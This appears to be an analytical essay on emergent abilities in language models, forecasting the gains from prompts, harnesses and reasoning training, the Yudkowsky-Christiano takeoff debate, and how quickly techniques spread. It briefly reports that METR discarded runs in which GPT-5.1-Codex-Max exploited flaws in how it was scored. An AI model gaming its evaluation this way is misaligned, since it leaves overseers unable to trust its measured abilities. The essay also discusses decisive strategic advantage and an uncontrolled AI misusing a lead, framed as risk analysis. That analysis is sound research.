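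Wei, Tay and colleagues also call a technique emergent if it helps only above some model size. They put that threshold at 68 billion weights for chain of thought on word problems and 175 billion for "Let's think step by step", but only 40 million for training a model to write out the steps of 8-digit additions. These thresholds vary between models. On MultiArith, chain of thought raised PaLM's score by nearly 12 points at 8 billion weights but lowered LaMDA's at the same size.

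Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the jumps usually come from the scoring. Suppose that an answer has five digits and counts only if all five are right. If the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 60% to 80% to 95%, the share of right answers goes from 8% to 33% to 77%. Scoring each digit separately would show steady progress throughout. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) puts the general case in a formula. If Z is a model's underlying score and a task counts as solved only when Z exceeds a threshold τ, the benchmark reports

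A = P(Z > τ),

which can shoot up while Z rises slowly.

Wei, Tay and colleagues had themselves found some evidence that strict scoring can hide gradual improvement. On six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss on the correct answers improved in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they thought strict scoring was at best part of the explanation for the jumps, because the jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, where an answer can't be partly right.

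Later work found jumps with smoother measures too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, by the probability they gave to the correct option. This probability began to rise only once the loss had fallen below a certain point. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that were trained to add and differed only in their random starting point. Their results fell into two clusters even on a continuous measure. Developers usually train only one large model at each size, so a chance difference between models could look like a threshold.

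If the scoring method creates the apparent jump in ability, smaller models already have part of that ability, and testers can detect it by giving partial credit or taking many samples. If the jump is real, no prompt will bring the ability out of a model below the threshold, and tests on small models will give little warning of the jump.

Neither view accounts for the gain from a new prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues compare different ways of scoring the same outputs, whereas chain of thought changes the outputs. LaMDA rose from 7.6% to 44.9% with the same weights and scoring rule. A more lenient rule might have shown that the direct answers were slowly improving, but it couldn't have shown what the model would do when it wrote out its steps.

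### Predicting a technique's effect from weaker models

Once a technique exists, its effect on stronger models is partly predictable. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used 77 public models from 21 families instead of training their own. Training compute is a poor common scale for such a mixture, because some developers get much more ability from the same compute than others. They therefore built a scale from test results:

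1. Collect each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks.
2. Combine them into three numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃, which together capture about 97% of the variation between models. The first is roughly general ability, and the others reflect mainly reasoning and programming.
3. Using only the weaker models, fit an S-shaped curve from these numbers to the error rate on the task of interest.
4. Use the curve to predict the stronger models' scores.

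The curve in step 3 is

error rate = σ(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α), with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where the βs and α are fitted constants.

For GSM8K, Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to direct answers, one to chain of thought and one to a vote among five chains. They left GSM8K out of the benchmarks in step 1 so that they wouldn't be using GSM8K scores to predict themselves. They fitted the curves to the 47 weaker models, which had used no more training compute than the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, and tested them on the other 30. The curves predicted the stronger models' scores well under all three methods, and more reliably than fits to training compute or model size. They also showed that the benefit of chain of thought grows much faster with ability than the extra benefit of voting.

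Ruan and colleagues measured error as the mean squared difference between predicted and actual accuracy, so an error of 0.01 means a typical miss of 10 percentage points. On four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei, Tay and colleagues had called emergent, their method had much lower errors than fits to training compute. With this many models, the apparent jumps became smooth but steep curves. Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024, before some of the test models existed. By September there were 20 new models, including one with 405 billion weights, and the predictions for the four tasks remained accurate.

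There is less evidence for their claim to have predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, because the test set contained only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other. The method also needs some weaker models that already score slightly above chance, so it could not have extrapolated from the three smallest LaMDA models alone.

### Seeing an ability early through further training

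In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict abilities on which every available model still scored no better than chance. They found that fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of a particular task, makes an ability appear in weaker models than prompting does, and that more examples make it appear in weaker models still. From this trend, they estimated how capable a model would need to be for the ability to appear with almost no examples, as in an ordinary prompt.

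They describe performance as flat until the loss L falls to a point E, after which it rises in a straight line:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

Here B is the score at chance and A is the slope. The point E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C,

where k, α and C are fitted constants. To predict when prompting alone will work, they set D to the number of examples in the prompt.

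Snell and colleagues fitted these formulas to partly trained versions of a 3-billion-weight model and checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion weights. On all four benchmarks, the predicted point was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) of the true one. They then removed the best of the small models to see how early the prediction would have worked.

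| Benchmark | How far ahead, in training compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical sentences) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

An error of 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues also predicted when Llama 2 models would begin to solve APPS, a hard set of programming problems on which the 70-billion-weight version scored 0.16%. They estimated that this would happen about 0.15 nats beyond that model, at about 325 billion weights, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats could mean a factor of two or three in size. Nobody has checked this prediction, because Meta didn't train a larger Llama 2.

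Predicting results across a fourfold increase in compute gives much less warning than the thousandfold increase OpenAI reported when it predicted GPT-4's scores on tasks where smaller models had already begun to succeed. Snell and colleagues also don't know whether fine-tuning brings out an ability the model already has or speeds up the learning of a new one, and it would measure latent capability only in the first case. They warn that the method may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills.

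### A second axis for the compute spent on answers

An ordinary scaling curve plots performance against training compute alone. Voting, search and long chains of thought use compute on each answer instead, so forecasters can add a second axis for it. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) drew lines on such a chart connecting the mixtures of the two kinds of compute that give the same performance. The table shows how much extra compute per answer could replace a given amount of training.

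| Method | Increase in compute per answer | Reduction in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search in the board game Hex, at low levels of play | about 40 times | 10 times |
| Many samples, costly to check | about 28 times | 10 times |
| Many samples, cheap to check | up to 1 million times | up to 1,000 times |

A millionfold increase in the compute used to run a model may be small next to its training compute. As a rule of thumb, Villalobos and Atkinson estimate that running a model once takes about the square root of the number of operations used to train it. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations would then need about 10¹² for one run, and a million runs would use a millionth of the training compute. That is little compute for one important question, but a great deal if a product has to use it for each of its millions of users.

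Training and inference compute can replace each other only up to a point. Past it, the lines of constant performance on a plot of one against the other turn vertical or horizontal, and adding more of one no longer reduces the amount needed of the other. Villalobos and Atkinson expected that combining methods would usually cut training compute by at most a factor of 100 to 1,000.

Data from reasoning models roughly agree. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) compares models trained with about 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations. To reach 70% on the science questions of GPQA, the first group needed 1.6 million tokens and the second needed 111,300. The paper describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25 times, but the two figures differ by a factor of 14. Even that may overstate the extra inference compute, since models trained with less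 compute are often smaller and use less for each token. The models also come from different developers, so they differ in more than training compute.

In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores level off after a certain number of tokens in every period, though newer models usually level off later. How well extra tokens substitute for training compute also depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which used nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss-20b, gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming. On the customer-service tasks of tau2-bench, the smaller model gained more. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a theoretical analysis, similarly finds that extra compute on answers beats extra training only if the task is easy enough and the candidate answers can be scored well.

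Developers can now plan for both training and sampling before they train a model. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) shows how to choose a model's size, its amount of training data and the number of samples per question together. If users will draw many samples, the best choice is a smaller model trained on more data than the usual scaling laws recommend.

The second axis makes gains from voting or longer reasoning more predictable, but it can't account for a harness that produces better results with the same compute. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score while lowering the cost. A curve fitted to the first harness's results would have predicted a lower score at the lower cost.

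### Techniques nobody has tried

Each of these methods needs data that exist only after someone has had the relevant idea. Ruan and colleagues could predict the benefit of chain of thought because other researchers had already invented it, so Ruan's team could run it on 47 weak models. Snell and colleagues needed examples of the task to train on. A chart with two axes needs at least one known way of using compute to produce answers.

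New techniques sometimes have precursors. By 2021, researchers had trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad", and OpenAI had trained a GPT-3 model on worked solutions to the GSM8K problems. A forecaster who knew of this work might have guessed that worked examples in a prompt would help too. But no one knew how large the gain would be until someone tried it, and a trial on a small LaMDA model would have given the wrong answer.

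Forecasters can still allow for unknown techniques, for instance by adding a margin based on the typical gains in Davidson and colleagues' survey. The survey covers only techniques that worked well enough to publish, so it is little help in estimating how often new ideas succeed. Forecasters also can't use it to predict which tasks the next technique will affect.

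## Whether elicitation jumps are discontinuities

Forecasters can't predict when the next technique will arrive or which tasks it will affect, so the gains from a new prompt or harness can be a surprise. Whether these surprises make AI progress discontinuous depends on how one defines a discontinuity and which scores one tracks, because a technique that triples one model's score may barely raise the best score by any model.

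### Two views of progress

The dispute about abrupt progress goes back to a 2008 debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, also expects continuous progress, though much faster. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will have built a slightly weaker one that has already changed the world a great deal. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

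In a written debate with Yudkowsky in 2021, Christiano argued that big jumps are more likely when few people work on a problem, because one good idea or one large budget can then produce a big improvement. Once a problem is valuable, well-funded teams compete on it and soon find the easy improvements. He expected big jumps to remain common for individual AI projects but not for the best system in the field.

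Yudkowsky replied that a small change in design can have an enormous effect. Chimpanzees share nearly all of their brain design with humans, but they have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. A nuclear pile just below the point where its chain reaction sustains itself is almost identical to one just above it, but the two behave very differently. He accepts that every invention has precursors but denies that its effect must be proportional to how much it differs from them. He also thinks that breakthroughs often come from a neglected part of an active field, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane did.

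Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how to interpret progress in the board game Go. Christiano estimated that DeepMind's AlphaZero was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012 on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, so this was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for extra hardware and flaws in the ratings, he settled on about ten years. He thought the jump was possible because so few people had worked on Go before. Yudkowsky objected that people can always find a measure afterwards that makes a surprise look predictable.

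### What each view implies for prompts and harnesses

Christiano's view implies that a new technique should help most on tasks that few people have worked on, and should raise individual models' scores more than it raises the record. Coding harnesses fit this fairly well. SWE-agent raised GPT-4 Turbo's score nearly sevenfold in 2024, when SWE-bench was new, but by 2026 good coding harnesses differed by a few points in most comparisons. The largest recent gap was on ARC-AGI-3, which was six months old.

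Yudkowsky's view implies that an occasional insight will unlock a wide range of abilities at once. The clearest evidence for this view would be a prompt or harness that greatly improved a fixed model on many unrelated tasks.

Neither view gives a clear forecast for a particular benchmark. Yudkowsky said he would not necessarily predict a break in a trend that had two years of data, and that he could not have picked out Go in advance. He would have preferred to bet that some trends in a large collection would break upwards. Christiano was willing to bet on almost anything, including mathematics and coding benchmarks. For these, he would mainly have looked at how scores improved with model size and estimated how much developers would scale up. Applied to direct answers from the LaMDA models, that method would have missed the gain from chain-of-thought prompting entirely.

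Both men also allow for big jumps in individual systems, so a fixed model's sudden improvement is little evidence for either view. More demanding tests are needed to decide between them.

### Four tests for a discontinuity

1. The protocol should be the same before and after, apart from the change under study. Otherwise extra attempts or a more lenient scoring rule may explain the gain.
2. The jump should equal many years of earlier progress.
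3. It should appear across a broad range of tasks.
4. It should happen quickly by the calendar, leaving people little time to react.

The second test follows AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*. A researcher decides whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential, then calculates how many years ahead of that trend the new result is. Ten years counts as substantial and a hundred as large. The test requires at least two earlier data points, and AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" only if it clearly departs from an established trend.

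The method also avoids measures that hardly anyone cares about, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street, because someone can nearly always find a jump by choosing a narrow enough measure. This is also a reason to test for breadth.

### Converting gains into years

If a technique has a compute-equivalent gain of g, and training compute grows fivefold a year, the technique is worth

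years = log g / log 5.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives this growth rate for the models that use the most compute. Training compute grew much more slowly for the models with the best scores. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of them used less than three times its training compute, which means growth of less than about 1.55-fold a year. The table shows both conversions for gains in the range that Davidson and colleagues found typical.

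| Compute-equivalent gain | Years at fivefold growth | Years at 1.55-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 5.2 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| 30 | 2.1 | 7.7 |

At fivefold growth a year, a 5- to 20-fold gain equals about 1.0 to 1.9 years of growth, and only on the tasks where the technique works. A technique would need a gain of 5¹⁰, or nearly ten million, to equal ten years of growth.

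The gains look much closer to the threshold in the last column, and even slower growth would push some of them over it. But the column is a poor measure of earlier progress, because the best models improved a great deal in those years without much more training compute. Epoch AI explains that developers got better returns from reasoning training, which cut the compute needed in the main stage of training by roughly a factor of ten.

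Even the fivefold column probably overstates the gains, since it includes only growth in compute. Suppose that better training methods also cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of three each year. A year of progress would then equal a factor of 15, and fivefold to twentyfold gains would equal only 0.6 to 1.1 years of progress.

### The GSM8K record in 2022

Chain of thought raised PaLM's score on GSM8K by 39 points to 56.9%, but that beat the previous record of 55% by only 1.9 points, as Christiano's view would suggest. Cobbe and colleagues had set that record in 2021 by training GPT-3 further and adding a verifier, so the leading system already had much of the available gain from an earlier technique.

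However, the record comparison uses unequal protocols. The verifier chose among many candidate solutions, whereas PaLM gave one. Without the verifier, the further-trained GPT-3 solved 33%, so the best single-answer score rose by about 24 points. Part of that rise came from PaLM being about three times as large as GPT-3.

The two-point figure also depends on the cutoff date. A later Codex model reached 63.1% with chain of thought, 8 points above the old record. With voting among 40 answers, also published in 2022, PaLM reached 74.4% and Codex 78.0%. Prompting and sampling helped raise the record by at least 23 points between 2021 and the end of 2022.

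That is a large rise, but it can't be converted directly into years. GSM8K first appeared in 2021, so there was no earlier trend to compare the rise with, and AI Impacts' method would exclude it. The best substitute is to convert through compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that using chain of thought on GSM8K is equivalent to using about 9 times as much training compute, which converts to 1.4 years.

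The gain was fairly broad, since it also appeared on other problems that take several steps, but chain of thought did little for single-step problems. The new prompt worked immediately on existing models, although the idea took longer to develop, from the scratchpads of 2021 to o1 in September 2024.

### Reasoning models and the broad index

Reasoning models are a better test of breadth, although their gains aren't elicitation gains because their developers changed the weights. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI reports that the best score on its broad Capabilities Index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

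We can check whether this was a jump by projecting the earlier rate forward from GPT-4, which scored 125.8 in March 2023, and comparing later models' scores with that projection. The scores below come from the same Epoch AI page and from Epoch AI's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Date | Actual score | Score at the earlier rate | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | 139.6 | 4 months |
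| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 144.9 | 8 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | 153.4 | 21 months |

The models' lead over the line grew steadily, as it would if the slope had changed. A single jump would have put o1 far above the line and left later models about the same distance ahead. The sizes of the leads are approximate because they depend on starting from GPT-4, which may itself have been above the trend.

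Reasoning training is a plausible cause of the faster growth, but OpenAI announced o1 five months after the date when Epoch AI's trend changes. Epoch's estimate of that date may be off by a few months, or other improvements may have started the acceleration.

### A jump on one benchmark

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter. This 37-point gain was immediate, and it comes from a more closely matched comparison than most, because ARC Prize ran the same model on the same games and changed only the harness.

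The jump is small when measured in years of earlier progress. The best score was below 1% when the benchmark came out in March 2026, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, so the record rose by about 7.4 points a month. At that rate, Astra's Standard score was only about three months ahead of the trend, and its Provider Adapter score about eight. These figures mean little because the earlier trend was so short and steep, and the second also mixes two harnesses. Still, they show how a large rise in points can be a modest jump by AI Impacts' method.

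The gain was also narrow. From GPT-5 to Astra, the index rose by about 16 points a year, close to the 15 that Epoch AI had measured before. Better memory also seems to matter less in programming, where an agent can reread its files. Astra's 99.9% therefore shows that a harness had kept the model from using much of its ability on these games, not that AI in general had suddenly improved.

### What a smooth trend can hide

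The index already includes the effects of new techniques, so its smoothness doesn't show that they are harmless. Developers adopted better prompts, longer reasoning and better harnesses as they appeared, and these helped produce the scores that make up the trend. The index can stay smooth even if some of the gains that contribute to it are abrupt. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about world output, which he expects to stay on trend until very late because it adds up so many different things.

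In a simple average of 40 benchmarks, a rise from 63% to 100% on one of them adds less than a point. If that benchmark measures the ability to break into computers, the rise could matter more than everything else in the average. The Naptime harness produced a similarly large rise in GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflow tests, from 0.20 to a perfect 1.00, with 20 attempts in both set-ups.

Christiano's reply is that many small discoveries average out, which makes the total predictable even if no single discovery is. Suppose that N independent discoveries arrive each year, and that their gains, measured as logarithms of compute, have mean m and standard deviation s. The year's total has mean Nm and standard deviation s√N, so its relative variation is

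(s / m) / √N.

If the standard deviation of the gains from individual discoveries equals their mean, the total gain in a year typically varies by 100% with one discovery a year, 20% with 25 and 10% with 100. Progress should therefore become smoother as more people work on AI and make more discoveries.

The argument works only if no discovery is much larger than the rest, since one worth 50 ordinary discoveries would stand out in any year. The discoveries must also be fairly independent, which they would not be if each made the next easier to find. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree mainly about whether such large discoveries exist in AI, and a smooth average of ordinary ones can't settle that.

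On its own, the index covers too little time to rule out ten-year jumps at a rate of nearly one a year. It contains none between March 2023 and September 2026, since its whole rise over that period equals only about five years of progress at the earlier rate. But if ten-year jumps happened at random 0.86 times a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in those three and a half years (e^(−0.86 × 3.5) ≈ 0.05).

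Other technologies have a much longer history. In 37 technological trends, AI Impacts' researchers found ten events that caused robust discontinuities equal to more than a hundred years of progress at the previous rate, and five more that caused discontinuities of ten to a hundred years. They had looked for trends that were likely to contain jumps, so the true frequency is probably much lower. Large discontinuities happen, but these figures don't show how likely one is in AI.

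### Different definitions, different verdicts

If a discontinuity is any sudden rise in one model's score on one test, elicitation often produces one. PaLM's score on GSM8K tripled without further training when the examples in its prompt changed.

The typical gains are not discontinuities by AI Impacts' standard. They are worth one or two years of growth in compute on the tasks where they apply, far short of the ten-year threshold. The acceleration after April 2024 isn't a discontinuity either, because when progress speeds up and stays fast, AI Impacts generally starts a new trend at the third data point instead of counting every later result as a jump.

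Christiano's definition concerns world output, which benchmark scores don't measure. The evidence on prompts and harnesses supports his account of how improvements accumulate, but it can't show whether output will double over a four-year period before it doubles over a one-year period.

Yudkowsky's view has been neither confirmed nor ruled out. No known prompt or harness has greatly improved a fixed model at nearly everything, though chain of thought came closest. This is some evidence against frequent insights of the kind he describes, but he never said how often to expect them. Christiano complained in 2021 that Yudkowsky claimed support from past surprises without making predictions that could fail, and the same problem makes it hard to test Yudkowsky's view against results since then.

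AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is far too high for safety testing. METR judged that even a time horizon about 7.4 times the one it measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would be too short to be dangerous. On AISI's security tasks, raising the token limit alone multiplied the best models' time horizon by about seven. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the tasks and required success rates differ, but a change much too small for AI Impacts to call a discontinuity could use up most of a margin like METR's.

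## How fast techniques spread and who gains from them

A technique worth only a year or two of progress could still matter a great deal if only one developer had it, because that developer might pull far ahead before its rivals knew what had changed. If the technique spreads immediately, nobody pulls ahead, but everyone with a suitable model gains the new ability, including people who want to misuse it.

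### The case for one developer pulling ahead

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the lead is relative to what everyone else has. A technology that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

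A private discovery about prompts or harnesses could give a developer this advantage only if the gain were large, nobody else had it, and it lasted long enough to use.

A team would probably need a very large gain to outcompete the rest of the world. *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter, includes an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive. Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output, though he thought a very fast change in capability could be decisive, especially if it surprised most of the world. Leading AI companies now have much bigger budgets, so they would need a smaller factor, but typical compute-equivalent gains are between 5 and 30, and only on some tasks.

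Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that even gradual progress could give one project a decisive advantage over all others. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a great power with a 30-year lead in the industrial era could have conquered everyone else, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be enough at the faster pace. In his model, each project can use all public ideas plus its own secret ones, so the leader can stay ahead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. He put the chance that some project would gain such an advantage at 30% or more.

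Kokotajlo later withdrew the central step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. A project with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead of rivals that gain 100 ideas a year. If public research then speeds up tenfold, the rivals gain 1,000 ideas a year and need less than four months to catch up. By Kokotajlo's own conversion, the leader would need three years.

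Elicitation gains shrink in the same way. A twentyfold compute-equivalent gain equals 1.9 years of progress when training compute grows fivefold a year, but only about ten weeks if progress is ten times faster. Kokotajlo still thinks a company could gain a decisive advantage if it did a large share of the important research itself, and guesses that 30% would probably be enough.

### How long three techniques stayed exclusive

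The table gives the delay between a technique's first release and a version that anyone could use.

| Technique | First release | Public version | Delay | What others had to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | January 2022 | January 2022 | none | a few worked examples, later one sentence |
| Reasoning training | September 2024 (o1) | January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) | about 4 months | a training run |
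| Coding harness | February 2025 (Claude Code) | 2026 at the latest (OpenCode, mini-SWE-agent) | less than 2 years | code |

Anyone with access to GPT-3 could try chain of thought on the day Wei and colleagues published it. The idea was older. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, recalls that several people found it independently within two months of GPT-3's release in 2020, and that OpenAI staff had discussed it before they trained the model. The technique was public for about a year and a half, but hardly anyone used it. Christiano says this was because few people had access to GPT-3 and the method didn't yet work very well.

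OpenAI kept its method for o1 secret, so competitors had to work out their own. Google and Anthropic soon did so, according to *AI in 2025*, a review by the research organisation FAR.AI. DeepSeek then published R1's weights, so anyone could copy the result by downloading them. R1 came out four months after OpenAI announced o1. A lead of that length is just inside the range that Kokotajlo considered decisive, but that range was for a world in which progress is 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. OpenAI's actual lead was longer, because it must have had the method for some time before announcing o1.

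Some open coding harnesses came first. Yang and colleagues released SWE-agent's code in 2024, before Anthropic offered Claude Code. The two-year figure is an upper limit because it comes from tests in 2026, in which open harnesses did about as well as Claude Code on most software bugs. The open harnesses may have caught up much earlier.

Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) generalise from cases like these in *Position*, a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. They write that a scaffold, unlike a proprietary model, "proliferates freely" once people know the recipe. Their example is Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger and was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Several outside teams have also built systems that search for flaws automatically.

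These cases show that techniques are hard to keep secret once a product reveals that something is possible. They can't rule out a long-lasting secret, since a technique that a company has kept hidden would not be in the table.

### What doesn't spread with the recipe

Some parts of a system stay under its owner's control even when everyone knows how the system works. One is the encrypted private reasoning that models such as GPT-6 Astra reuse between moves. A customer can't read it, move it to another company's model, or use it after the provider withdraws the feature. People who run a model with public weights avoid these limits because they can save the whole chain of thought themselves.

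Companies also have harnesses they don't release. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 3 points higher with Anthropic's unpublished harness than with the best public one, though the harness may not account for the whole difference. Unreleased models could give companies a larger advantage. In its safety margin for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had already had an equally capable model for 60 days. Outsiders can't reproduce an unreleased model's results with a better prompt, and they may not know the model exists.

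Goemans and colleagues use the term "asset gain" for improvements that depend on things few people have, such as classified data, undisclosed software flaws or specialised military hardware. They expect governments to increasingly combine such assets with AI, and say the size of the gains is very hard to estimate because testers have no access to the assets.

Who gains also depends on who has the computing power to run many agents. AISI's long security runs cost about $10 each, so almost anyone can afford one, but running ten thousand a day would cost $36.5 million a year. Mowshowitz notes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI becomes able to do most work, how much of it a country or company can run will help determine its economic power, much as its labour force does now.

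A free technique can benefit some people much more than others. Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), compares this to a mining company that invents a way to reach previously inaccessible ore. Competitors may copy the method, but the company still profits because it owns some of that ore. Similarly, a better harness for running a thousand agents at once most helps those with enough processors to run them.

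Goemans and colleagues emphasise instead that extra computation helps weaker models catch up. They cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. This narrows the gap only if the stronger model isn't given extra computation too. But once both models can do a particular harmful task, it no longer matters much which is stronger.

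### Christiano's argument for sharing

If a company keeps its discoveries about agents to itself, other people may underestimate what existing models can do. In his 2023 essay, Christiano argues for publishing tests of language model agents, the results of those tests, and descriptions of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. He would include small improvements in agent design when they are hard to separate from the results.

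Part of his case concerns capability overhang, meaning ability that existing models have but nobody yet uses. In 2023, companies were spending billions on bigger models. If they spent only millions on agents, he reasoned, a little extra investment could later produce a large, sudden improvement. He compared this to "dry tinder". Improving agents early would use up the easy gains while models were still weak, leaving less room for a sudden jump later.

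Christiano guesses that speeding up AI by one day through better agents gives back half a day later, when the easy improvements have run out. Let c be the share of a day given back, and v the value of a later day compared with a day now. The net value of the one-day acceleration is

c × v − 1.

He thinks a day when AI is very powerful is worth at least twice as much as a present day for technical safety research, because researchers will then have more realistic systems to study. He expects the ratio to be even higher for policy. The table shows the net value, in present days, across his range for c.

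| Share of a day given back | Later day worth 2 | Later day worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0.9 | +0.8 | +2.6 |

His central guesses work out to exactly zero, which fits his ambivalence about whether better agents are good or bad overall. He strongly discourages anyone from deliberately speeding up agents to improve safety. He is much more confident that sharing test results is beneficial. Developers who underestimate a model may not protect it properly, and governments respond mainly to abilities they know about. People outside the field learn the most from such results, while those pushing AI forward already have a good sense of what models can do. His "wild guess" is that the benefits are 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from any acceleration.

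Christiano also thought that agents were an unusually safe kind of AI, because they work in steps that people can read and can reach a given level of ability with less powerful models. This view has held up less well, since developers now use reinforcement learning to train models on whole tasks, and some hide the chain of thought from users. He hoped that agents might become as useful as people before they seriously exploited flaws in how they were scored, but METR had to discard runs in which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max exploited such flaws.

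### The dispute over publishing

In the 2025 post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, Gabriel Alfour, who had studied open models at the AI company Conjecture, agrees with Christiano that hidden ability is dangerous. He writes that when GPT-3 came out, people didn't know about most of the abilities they have since found in it. Companies now move to the next model before they have fully explored the current one. A safety rule triggered by a certain score may then take effect too late.

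But Alfour also sees a downside to looking for hidden ability, because techniques that work on weak models often work on stronger ones. In the discussion below the post, a critic of METR argued that testers either miss important abilities and make people feel safer than they should, or do public research on making models more capable.

Other participants doubted that the overhang was large. One thought it had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning had already brought out many of the abilities that were easy to elicit. They guessed that spending far more on each answer might make abilities available 6 to 12 months earlier, but would be too expensive to be practical. Another asked for a concrete task that current models fail but could do with better elicitation. Someone replied that in three years people would know much more about using these models, even if nobody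 could name an example yet.

A third participant suggested it would be better to test whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could match current ones when used as well as possible. GPT-4 would fail this test, since it stayed far behind GPT-5 on GAIA even in much better harnesses. But changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games in 2026. The overhang seems small where companies have worked hard, as in programming, and may be large elsewhere. Several participants made a similar guess about simulated businesses and web browsing, which had received much less effort than coding.

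Publishing a technique can also help people who want to do harm. One commenter proposed telling policymakers that a model could, for instance, explain how to make a biological weapon, while keeping the prompt secret. Kinniment and colleagues did something similar in 2023, publishing their agents' results without transcripts or full details of the agents, though Christiano wanted the group to share considerably more. Withholding a method works less well when the method is as simple as asking for the steps, because describing the result reveals most of the method. It also offers little protection against capable attackers. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built its own complex scaffold around Claude Code in 2025.

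More openness could make a race between developers more dangerous too. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) model teams that can cut safety precautions to finish first, and find that the danger can increase when teams know more about one another's capabilities. Their model assumes that the first AI to succeed will be transformative, so even a small lead matters enormously. A small lead matters less if rivals can copy each advance within months. Kokotajlo now favours openness between rivals. In *AI 2040*, a plan he co-wrote for delaying superintelligence, the United States and China share a great deal about their AI research to avoid a race, according to a Lawfare podcast.

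### One leader or everyone at once

The main danger of a secret technique is that one organisation, or an AI it has failed to control, could misuse the lead. If the technique is public, everyone gains the ability at once, so no one moves ahead, but many more people can cause harm.

Suppose that each holder of a dangerous ability has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. With one holder, the chance of misuse is 0.01%. With 10,000 independent holders it is

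1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Spreading an ability to more actors may raise the risk of attacks while reducing the risk that one actor dominates. A single leader could still be the greater danger if it could do far more damage.

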